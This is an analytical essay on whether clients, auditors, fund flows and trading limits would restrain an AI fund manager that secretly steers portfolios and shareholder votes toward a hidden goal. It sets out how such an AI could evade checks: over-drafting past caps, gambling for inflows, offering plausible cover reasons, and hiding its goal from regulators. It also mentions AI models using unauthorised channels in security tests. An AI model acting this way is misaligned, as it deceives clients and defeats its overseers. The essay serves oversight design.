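If the AI in the five-company fund drafts a portfolio with 20 per cent in the power company and the cap is 15 per cent, correcting the draft to the nearest permitted portfolio cuts that holding to 15 per cent and adds 1.25 points to each of the other four. Kukreja and colleagues consider it a strength that such corrections usually preserve the model's intention. It is a weakness when the AI is steering, because the AI can get the largest permitted holding in the power company by always drafting more than the cap. A client could instead have the program reject the whole draft, and count how often the drafts exceed each company's cap.

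Training an AI to respect a mandate only partly prevents violations. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) studies trading agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Agents without any constraint violated the mandate on 96 to 98 per cent of days. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation lowered this to 33.4 per cent. A simple program that spread the money evenly within the rules had no violations. Agents trained to internalise the mandate earned about 41 per cent over the test period, while the unconstrained ones earned between 92 and 116 per cent. An AI that cares about returns, for their own sake or to attract capital, therefore has a motive to break the mandate and accept the penalty.

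*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a trading system built to remove that option. Its agents can revise some of their own instructions, but the hard rules are in code that no instruction can change, and every order must pass them before it reaches the broker. Another AI then reviews the plan. It can reject or shrink the plan but cannot approve anything the code has blocked, and if the review fails for technical reasons, the order is not placed.

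Somebody still has to turn the mandate into numbers. *OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing AI portfolio managers, translates "conservative" into a maximum of 5 per cent per company and 30 holdings, with 10 per cent in cash. If the client describes its wishes in its own words, a language model translates them once, before trading starts. A steering AI that did this translation could choose the loosest reasonable reading, so the client should approve the numbers itself. The program that enforces the limits also has to run where the AI cannot alter it, which is a real concern because OpenAI's models used unauthorised channels in the security tests.

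A trading system can enforce limits on holdings because it can compare a holding of 20 per cent with a limit of 15. It is least able to enforce the rules that most directly concern steering, because it cannot calculate whether a vote against a director, for example, serves "solely" the clients' financial interests.

### AI in shareholder voting

Managers have begun to use AI for these decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset management business was dropping outside proxy advisers and would rely on an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, for its votes at American companies. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, so people remain responsible for the vote. American rules require investment advisers to have written policies for voting in their clients' best interests, whatever software they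 use.

The protection human reviewers provide depends on how many recommendations they examine. If each of 3,000 meetings has ten items, the system produces 30,000 recommendations a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take 5,000 hours. Since most American companies hold their meetings in spring, that would occupy about ten people for three months. A large firm can afford the staff, but avoiding this work is one reason to adopt AI.

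Checking a random sample is cheaper but much less effective. Suppose the AI steers 20 of the 30,000 votes. If reviewers pick 300 at random, they have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of the 20, and they might not recognise that it was steered. They would do better to focus on close votes, large holdings and any recommendation that departs from the written policy or from what most other managers do.

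Replacing proxy advisers with AI also changes who might notice a problem. Companies and investors can read and criticise a proxy adviser's published guidelines, and many clients receive the same advice. An in-house system's reasoning stays within one firm unless the firm publishes it. But if each manager developed its own system, a hidden goal in one of them would affect fewer votes than it would through an adviser with hundreds of clients. That benefit disappears if the systems all run on the same underlying model.

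### Which limits would bind, and how votes would show it

A cap on the share of each company's votes would restrain a steering AI more than any other limit on holdings, provided that the cap covered every fund using the same model and a separate program enforced it. Existing rules add up holdings by fund, by management company or by group of investors who have agreed to act together. Regulators could add them up by model only if fund houses had to disclose which model they use.

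A cap reduces the number of votes an AI has without affecting how it uses them. To check how it votes, clients and regulators need voting records, which can reveal a change in behaviour that would not show up in returns. BlackRock supported more than 40 per cent of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in 2021 and under 2 per cent in 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The change is visible in the records, but its cause is harder to identify because political pressure grew over those years and the proposals themselves may have changed.

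A voting record is more useful when it includes reasons. The same commentary reports that BlackRock opposed 124 directors in 2025 because their companies lagged on climate reporting. An auditor can check that reason by looking for companies that reported just as badly but whose directors BlackRock supported. If an AI said it opposed directors at power companies because of poor oversight, the auditor could check whether it had supported directors at retailers where oversight was just as poor.

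A persistent bias would show up fairly quickly. Suppose the written policy implies opposing 10 per cent of directors, and the AI opposes 20 per cent at power companies. Chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of 0.3/√n after n independent votes, so z reaches 2 when

n = (2 × 0.3 / 0.1)² = 36 votes

The AI might cast 36 votes on directors in one spring. It may often vote the same way on directors of the same company, so the auditor would want the votes to come from 36 companies rather than from four boards with nine directors each.

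Detection takes longer if the AI departs from the policy only in close votes. If 2 per cent of its 30,000 ballots are close and 3 per cent of those are at power companies, it has 18 useful opportunities a year, and the auditor needs about two years to collect 36. Detection through returns would take far longer, but the two-year estimate applies only if the auditor already suspects power companies. An auditor who tested fifty industries at the same threshold would expect at least one to look suspicious by chance.

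The auditor also needs the record promptly. American mutual funds publish their votes once a year, by the end of August for the twelve months to June, so a vote cast in July can stay unpublished for more than a year. Vanguard's settlement requires publication at least four times a year. The firm could also cover private meetings by logging each request the AI made and the company's later decision. If the record named the model behind each vote, an auditor could add up the stakes of all the fund houses that followed its advice and check whether, for example, five separate 4 per cent holdings had acted as a single 20 per cent holding.

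## Whether money leaves weak funds and joins strong ones

A poor return or a strange vote restrains an AI only if clients respond to it. The optimistic case used made-up client reactions to work out how quickly steering would shrink a fund. Economists have measured real ones by comparing how well funds did with how much money then entered or left them, which they call the flow–performance relationship. The usual measure over a year is

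flow = [assets at end − assets at start × (1 + return)] / assets at start

A fund that starts the year with $100 million and earns 10 per cent would end with $110 million if clients neither added nor withdrew money. If it ends with $125 million, clients added a net $15 million, so its flow is 15 per cent of starting assets.

### Private investors

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, applied this measure to 690 American share funds from 1971 to 1990. Each year they ranked every fund against others with the same objective, then estimated how its flow the next year depended on its rank. They let the effect of rank differ between the worst fifth of funds, the middle three-fifths and the best fifth.

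| Change in a fund's rank | Change in next year's flow (% of assets) |
|---|---|
| 5th to 15th percentile | −0.4 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| 45th to 55th percentile | +1.7 |
| 85th to 95th percentile | +16.3 |

Investors poured money into the best-performing funds but withdrew little from the worst. The data might have exaggerated this difference, because the company that sold the data normally deleted funds that had closed. Sirri and Tufano therefore repeated the test for 1987 to 1990, a period for which they also had records of 58 funds that closed. They counted each closure as a loss of all the fund's money and still found that investors responded only weakly to the worst results.

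On these figures, an AI whose fund is already in the bottom fifth could steer more heavily without losing any more clients. A star fund that fell from the 95th percentile to the 85th would miss out on new money worth 16 per cent of its assets. The penalty is small for a fund in the middle. If the yearly returns of similar funds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, giving up 0.5 per cent to steering moves an average fund from the 50th percentile to the 46th, which lowers its flow by about 0.7 per cent of assets.

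This pattern also gives an AI a reason to gamble. Suppose it can finish at the 60th percentile for certain, or take bigger bets that put it at the 90th or the 30th with equal probability. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, the safe choice brings in 6 per cent of assets more than the worst fund receives, while the gamble brings in an average of 13 per cent of assets more than the worst fund. An outsized stake in the power company is a bet of this kind, so an AI could use it to gain votes and raise its expected inflows. Investors seemed to dislike volatile funds, but each extra percentage point of monthly volatility reduced flows by only about 1 per cent of assets, and that estimate is uncertain.

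Private investors responded to visible costs. A fund that charged 1 percentage point less than another had flows higher by about 2.9 per cent of assets, and a fee cut of 0.2 points added about 4.2 per cent. Fee increases had no detectable effect. Investors are unlikely to react more strongly to the unannounced cost of an AI steering investments towards its hidden goals.

#### Whether losers really keep their money

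Later researchers dispute the lopsided pattern. Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, conclude that flows rise in a straight line with returns, and that the apparent rush into winners comes from pooling funds whose investors react differently. For example, if flows rise by 0.5 per cent of assets per percentile of rank for young funds and 0.1 per cent for old funds, each group's flows follow a straight line. But if young funds make up 20 per cent of funds at the 10th and 50th percentiles and 60 per cent at the 90th, the average flow curves upward, from 1.8 per cent at the 10th percentile to 9.0 per cent at the 50th and 30.6 per cent at the 90th.

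Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, tested young, small funds separately from older or larger ones and still found a curved relation between flows and performance in both groups. They used the sales and redemptions that American share funds reported each month between 2000 and 2013, whereas most earlier researchers had inferred net flows from changes in assets. The best third of funds drew large amounts of new money, as Sirri and Tufano had found. But redemptions also rose steeply as results worsened within the worst third, and net flows responded to both good and bad results in every year of the sample.

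Monthly data, a different period and the use of thirds instead of fifths could each explain why Yadav and Covachev found a penalty for poor performance and Sirri and Tufano did not. The newer data are the better guide for an AI-run fund today, and they support the view that money leaves weak funds. They also show that a fund can shrink even when its investors are not dissatisfied. The average fund lost 2.81 per cent of its assets to redemptions each month and gained 3.28 per cent from sales. If its sales stopped, ordinary redemptions would remove about 29 per cent of its assets in a year.

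*Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) reports that fund flows responded less to high performance after 2000, and that top funds attract less money when the average fund does well or when funds' returns are close together. Funds using the same AI would probably have similar returns, which would reduce the money flowing into any one of them.

How strongly investors react to a fund's weak results also depends on what the fund promised them. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) separates a fund's recent weak, middling and strong results and estimates how future flows respond to each. For ordinary funds, the coefficients are 0.061 for weak results, 0.080 for middling ones and 0.044 for strong ones, so investors respond to all three. For growth funds, whose investors expect volatile returns, the coefficient on weak results is only 0.023. Investors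 in income funds react to weak results much more strongly than investors in ordinary or growth funds. An AI would therefore lose fewer clients after weak results if its firm sold the fund as a growth fund.

### Pension schemes and other institutions

Pension schemes, endowments and foundations have staff and consultants to judge managers, so they ought to be a stronger check. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined the decisions of 3,400 such institutions between 1994 and 2003. They hired managers who had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not go on beating them. The managers they dismissed mostly matched their benchmarks afterwards and sometimes beat them. Institutions that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the old one.

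LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft of the study, and the published figures may differ. Managers of American shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0 per cent in the three years before institutions hired them and by 0.7 per cent in the three years after. Managers dismissed for poor returns beat their benchmarks by 4.3 per cent over the next three years. Their returns before dismissal had generally not been bad enough to rule out chance.

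The drop after hiring would help a steering AI go unnoticed. If it began to steer on the day a pension scheme hired it and then lost its lead over the benchmark, its record would look like that of most newly hired managers.

Dismissing managers on weak evidence can still help. Suppose a scheme reviews its manager every three years and dismisses any whose average active return is below −2 per cent a year. At a tracking error of 4 per cent, an honest AI that matches its benchmark on average has a 19 per cent chance of failing each review, compared with 33 per cent for an AI that gives up 1 per cent a year to steering. After nine years, about 53 per cent of the honest AIs would still have their contracts, compared with 30 per cent of those that steer. The rule gradually removes steering AIs without anyone detecting a hidden goal, but it also dismisses nearly half the honest ones. It doesn't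 help if the replacement runs on the same model.

#### Personal connections

In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023) studied 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American institutions between 2002 and 2017, covering more than $1.1 trillion. They compared each manager hired with the others who offered the same kind of investment at the time. A typical candidate had about a 1 per cent chance of being hired. A track record at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th raised that chance by 29 per cent, to roughly 1.25 per cent. A personal connection between the manager and the institution raised the chance by 18 per cent, and a strong connection raised it by 69 per cent.

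The connections did not lead to better returns. Over the next three years, the winners' returns were a total of 0.93 per cent below those of the managers the institutions had passed over. Public pension schemes accounted for the whole gap, and other institutions' choices did as well as the alternatives. Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reports a larger gap from separate research, in which each year's star managers took in almost twice as much new money as the laggards and then trailed them by 3.2 percentage points the following year.

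Institutions move money towards strong records, but salespeople can also win contracts. A firm's salespeople could sell an AI with a middling record, or keep a client disappointed by its returns, without knowing about the AI's hidden goal. Connections helped small managers and first-time hires most, and most firms that now sell AI-run funds fit that description.

The hiring process offers a better chance to question an AI than a later review of returns. Candidates usually answer a long questionnaire, the institution's staff or consultant may visit the firm, and two to five finalists present to the investment committee. A pension scheme could use these steps to ask which model makes the decisions, who can change it, and whether an outside auditor may rerun its past votes.

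### The robo-adviser that served its owner's bank

An automated investment service has already served an undisclosed interest at its clients' expense. In March 2015 the American broker Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (software that divides a client's money among funds to suit the client's goals and risk tolerance). Schwab advertised no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The portfolios kept between 6 and 29.4 per cent of clients' money in cash, depending on the portfolio.

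Schwab placed the cash with its own bank, which lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the clients and kept the difference. Schwab's required disclosures to clients said that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. But Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

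*SEC Fines Schwab $187M To Settle Charges It Misled Clients* reports, from the regulator's order, that Schwab's management set the cash levels in advance so that the bank would earn a minimum revenue to make up for the missing fee. One internal study found that the portfolios would do worse than a competitor's at every level of risk, even allowing for a hypothetical advisory fee. Another found that clients would have earned more if Schwab had put the cash into other low-risk assets. According to the order, when shares and other assets beat cash, the arrangement lowered returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have.

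The loss is easy to work out:

yearly cost = share held in cash × extra return on the alternative

If other low-risk assets paid 1 percentage point more than the bank did, clients lost between 0.06 and 0.29 per cent a year. The financial planner Michael Kitces compared the settlement to the revenue a typical robo-adviser would earn on about $75 billion, which implies a yearly fee of 0.25 per cent. Schwab's misleading statements ran for three years and eight months. By the waiting-time formula, a client would have needed a benchmark with a tracking error of about 0.24 per cent or less to detect a loss of 0.25 per cent a year in that time.

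Clients could see the cash in their accounts without using statistics, and Schwab disclosed that its bank earned income from it. But Schwab gave them a respectable reason for the amount instead of the true one. An AI that held too much of the power company could likewise justify the holding with a plausible forecast of electricity demand.

The SEC's announcement gives no figures for the programme's assets, so it is unclear whether clients left. Total assets would be a poor guide anyway, because a service that started with no assets in March 2015 could grow quickly even while unhappy clients left. A better test would compare its yearly redemptions with those of robo-advisers that held little cash.

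The regulator did act, but it settled only in June 2022, more than three years after Schwab had corrected its documents and withdrawn the advertisements in November 2018. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, which included a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the findings. Schwab said that it had dealt with the matter years earlier, that it did not hide how it earned revenue, and that cash belongs in any sound strategy.

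The hidden interest was the company's, and the software had no goal of its own and kept to the cash levels managers had chosen. This limits what the case can show about an AI with a hidden goal. The SEC could rely on internal studies in which Schwab's staff had calculated the cost to clients, but an AI that developed a hidden goal in training might leave no such study, and its firm would not know there was anything to disclose. The case does show that a client can monitor an automated portfolio, have an accurate list of its holdings and still be misled about why they were chosen.

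### Risks that hedge fund investors did not price

Hedge fund investors might be harder to mislead. Barth, Monin and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Risk* (2024) by comparing what managers tell the regulator with what investors do. Since 2013, large American hedge fund managers have had to estimate on a confidential form how much each of their big funds would gain or lose if share prices rose or fell by 5 or 20 per cent.

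These answers give the manager's own estimate of the fund's beta, which is how far the fund moves for each 1 per cent move in the market. If a manager expects to lose 10 per cent when shares fall 20 per cent, the beta is 0.5. Barth and colleagues subtracted the beta implied by the fund's past returns from the manager's estimate and called the result the beta gap. A positive gap means the manager thinks the fund is riskier than its past returns suggest. The average gap was close to zero, but a tenth of funds had a gap above 0.31.

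If shares beat cash by 5 percentage points a year, a beta gap of 0.3 means that 1.5 points of the fund's apparent alpha came from market risk rather than skill. The managers' estimates also helped predict how the funds would move.

To find out whether investors had this information, Barth and colleagues treated the beta that investors have in mind as a mixture:

investors' beta = ω × manager's beta + (1 − ω) × beta from past returns

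Barth and colleagues then estimated the weight ω from flows. If investors knew a fund was riskier than it looked, they would give it less credit for gains in a rising market and put in less money. The estimated ω was about 0.7 for funds whose managers saw less risk than past returns implied, and close to zero for funds whose managers saw more. Investors behaved as though managers told them when risk was lower than it looked but not when it was higher, though the researchers accept that investors might have known about the higher risk and ignored it.

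Investors gave the manager's view more weight in funds where insiders owned a large share. Even in those funds, investors did not seem to respond when the manager saw more risk than past returns implied. An AI owns no part of its fund, so its clients would lack even this partial protection.

In the first quarter of 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began and American shares fell by about 20 per cent, investors withdrew unusually large sums from funds with large positive gaps, even after allowing for their returns. Barth and colleagues put the difference in withdrawals between funds with large and small positive gaps at about 8 per cent of assets. That figure omits another term in their equation, which offsets about half the effect, so the difference was probably closer to 4 per cent.

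A hidden risk eventually produces a loss that clients can see, but an AI that pursues a hidden goal while holding benchmark weights may never produce one. The regulator's questionnaire would also be harder to adapt for AI. Human managers gave informative answers, and they can be prosecuted for lying deliberately. An AI that hid its goal from clients would presumably hide it from the regulator too, and the person who signed the form might believe the answers were true.

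#### How strongly clients react to a shortfall

The same study allows a rough check on the optimists' figures. On average, a fund whose alpha was 1 percentage point a month lower had quarterly flows that were lower by 1.8 per cent of its assets. A steering cost of 1 per cent a year lowers alpha by about a twelfth of a percentage point a month, so it would drive away about 0.15 per cent of assets each quarter, or 0.6 per cent a year. In Shleifer and Vishny's rule, where *a* measures how strongly clients react, this implies that *a* is about 1.6.

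At a = 1.6, an AI with a steering cost of 1 per cent a year still has 72 per cent of its capital after 20 years, compared with 54 per cent in the optimistic case for a moderate reaction. The estimate averages over good and bad results at large hedge funds, and clients of other funds may react more strongly. But clients of large hedge funds are among the best-informed investors, and their withdrawals would take only a modest amount of capital from a patient AI.

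### When investors cannot leave quickly

Some of that weak response may come from lock-ups and notice periods. The regulator's form records how soon investors may withdraw each part of a fund's capital, and Barth and colleagues averaged these waiting times. A fund that lets investors withdraw half its capital within 31 to 90 days and the other half within 181 to 365 days has an average wait of about 167 days. Their findings on hidden risk held when they compared funds with similar waits, so slow exits do not explain why investors overlooked it.

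A gate, which caps how much money can leave at once, can make withdrawals take much longer. Suppose investors in a $100 million hedge fund give a quarter's notice to withdraw a total of $60 million, and the fund pays out at most 20 per cent of its remaining assets each quarter. It pays $20 million, then $16 million, $12.8 million, $10.2 million and finally $1 million, 15 months after the investors gave notice. Companies normally hold a general meeting every year, so the AI would have at least one more chance to vote at almost every company whose shares it kept.

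An investor in a private equity fund can usually leave early only by selling their share to someone else, so an AI that ran the fund would lose no capital when a disappointed investor sold. The firm might raise less money for its next fund. But until the current fund sells the companies it owns, investors have to judge it largely on valuations that the firm supplies.

These restrictions let a manager hold assets that take months to sell, and they prevent frightened clients from forcing a sale at the worst time, as in Shleifer and Vishny's bond example. But clients could ask for a contract that suspends the lock-up if an auditor finds that an AI has voted or traded for an undisclosed purpose, or one that transfers the votes to someone else as soon as clients give notice. Transferring the votes would restrain the AI at once without forcing the fund to sell anything.

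### Chinese quantitative funds and American AI funds

In China, a very large amount of money has recently moved into funds that rely on AI. *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders*, a July 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that the assets of Chinese quantitative funds, which choose investments with mathematical models, more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan. In 2025 these funds beat funds run by human stock pickers by more than 20 percentage points. One large firm, Ubiquant, raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund in under two hours in May.

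Part of the growth in assets comes from returns on money already in the funds. The report does not separate these returns from new money, but the flow formula puts limits on each. Suppose the funds started with 1.3 trillion yuan, ended with 2.6 trillion, and received the new money at the end of the period.

| Average return over the period (%) | Growth from returns (trillion yuan) | New money (trillion yuan) | New money as share of growth (%) |
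|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 80 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 60 |
| 70 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 30 |

Lingjun, which led the 2025 rankings of large quantitative managers, returned a little over 70 per cent on average. Most of its rivals must have earned less, so new money probably supplied well over 30 per cent of the growth. The periods do not match exactly, because the growth in assets ran into 2026. Sales figures also suggest that new money contributed substantially. Managers launched 6,296 quantitative products in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before and 46 per cent of all new Chinese hedge funds.

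Lingjun's history is less comforting. In early 2024 its models placed a burst of sell orders so concentrated that the stock exchanges penalised it, and the firm fell into crisis. It tightened its risk limits, began monitoring trades in real time, and led the rankings within two years. The whole industry had faced blame for market turmoil, yet a year of high returns brought investors back in large numbers.

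New money can also raise the returns that attract it. If a fund spends its inflows on shares it already owns, its buying pushes up their prices and improves its record. *Ponzi Funds* (2024) examines whether investors chase self-inflated returns. Earlier research that it cites found that flows respond most to the latest month's returns, which would make this loop stronger than if investors judged funds on long-run averages. An AI that put its inflows into the companies it wanted to influence would gain shareholder votes and, for a while, a better record. Its returns would suffer later if the prices fell back.

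#### Why the American funds attracted so little

The few American ETFs that AI runs alone had also beaten the market, but they held only about $30 million in total. Ubiquant raised more than ten times that in two hours. A small fund must grow very fast to become noticeable, because even one that doubles every year takes almost seven years to grow from $10 million to $1 billion.

The length of the track record probably explains much of the difference. None of the American funds yet had the one-year return that Sirri and Tufano used to rank funds and that investors commonly see in published tables. Chinese quantitative managers already had clients and older funds they could cite.

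Marketing also affects which funds attract money. Sirri and Tufano found that funds from larger firms and those with more press attention grew faster, which they attributed to the effort of searching among hundreds of funds. Roussanov, Ruan and Wei estimate in *Marketing Mutual Funds* (2018) that marketing affects a fund's size nearly as much as performance and fees do. A new firm with one AI-run ETF has few salespeople, while Chinese distributors were already selling quantitative products in large volumes.

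The two groups of investors also had different alternatives. Chinese investors were leaving star stock pickers who had fallen more than 20 points behind, while an American who distrusts stock pickers can buy an index fund with very low fees. Low demand for AI-only ETFs is therefore poor evidence that investors distrust AI. Demand could rise quickly if one of these funds had a few good years and a large firm to sell it.

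The Chinese inflows support the pessimists' claim that high returns bring an AI more capital, but they do not show that the capital would help it steer companies. People run these firms, and many of the models trade too quickly to gain influence over a company. The firms' popular index-enhanced funds would be better suited to steering, because they hold many companies near benchmark weights. These funds follow an index and shift the weights slightly to beat it. Their average lead over their indices fell by more than half, to 4 per cent, in the period to the end of April 2026. If that lead keeps shrinking, the funds will probably attract less money.

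### Which investors would act

A large institution with its own portfolio would be the most useful check. It can dismiss a manager within weeks, see every holding and ask how each vote was cast. Goyal and Wahal found that institutions end contracts for many reasons besides poor returns, so a pension scheme could dismiss an AI over its voting record alone. But the scheme would have to look at that record, and the American Airlines committee did not seriously examine voting records until it was sued.

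Private investors would withdraw money from an AI whose performance fell into the worst third of funds. They are unlikely to react to a cost of a few tenths of a per cent, or to how the AI voted its shares. Many, like the clients of bank-owned funds outside the United States, rarely move their money at all. Savers in workplace schemes depend on whoever picks the funds on offer. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2013), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, found that a poor fund was less likely to be dropped from an American 401(k) plan if it belonged to the plan's own trustee. They found no evidence that savers offset this by moving their money. If that trustee's firm ran its funds with AI, the AI would keep savers' money through a long run of weak results.

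All these findings concern human managers. Clients might be quicker to leave an AI, because they have no personal loyalty to it, or slower, because they trust a machine to be impartial. Researchers could find out by comparing AI-run funds with human-run funds of the same size, style and recent return. They would need each fund's monthly sales and redemptions, the type of client and, for AI-run funds, the name of the model and the date of every change to it.

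There are currently too few AI-run funds for this comparison. Suppose funds' yearly flows have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of assets, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between the two groups after a bad year. They would need about 1,570 bad years in each group, counting each fund's years separately. Five AI-run funds would need about 300 years to reach that number even if every year were bad, while 1,000 funds that each had one bad year in three would need about five.

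Researchers could test now whether clients would leave a profitable AI that they knew was steering companies toward its own goals. They could show pension trustees pairs of managers with equal returns, one of which had cast odd shareholder votes at power companies, and ask which they would hire. If the votes made no difference, the trustees would split evenly, and 400 independent choices would measure the actual split to within about 5 percentage points. Researchers could then raise the odd voter's return in later pairs to find how much extra profit would lead trustees to overlook the votes.
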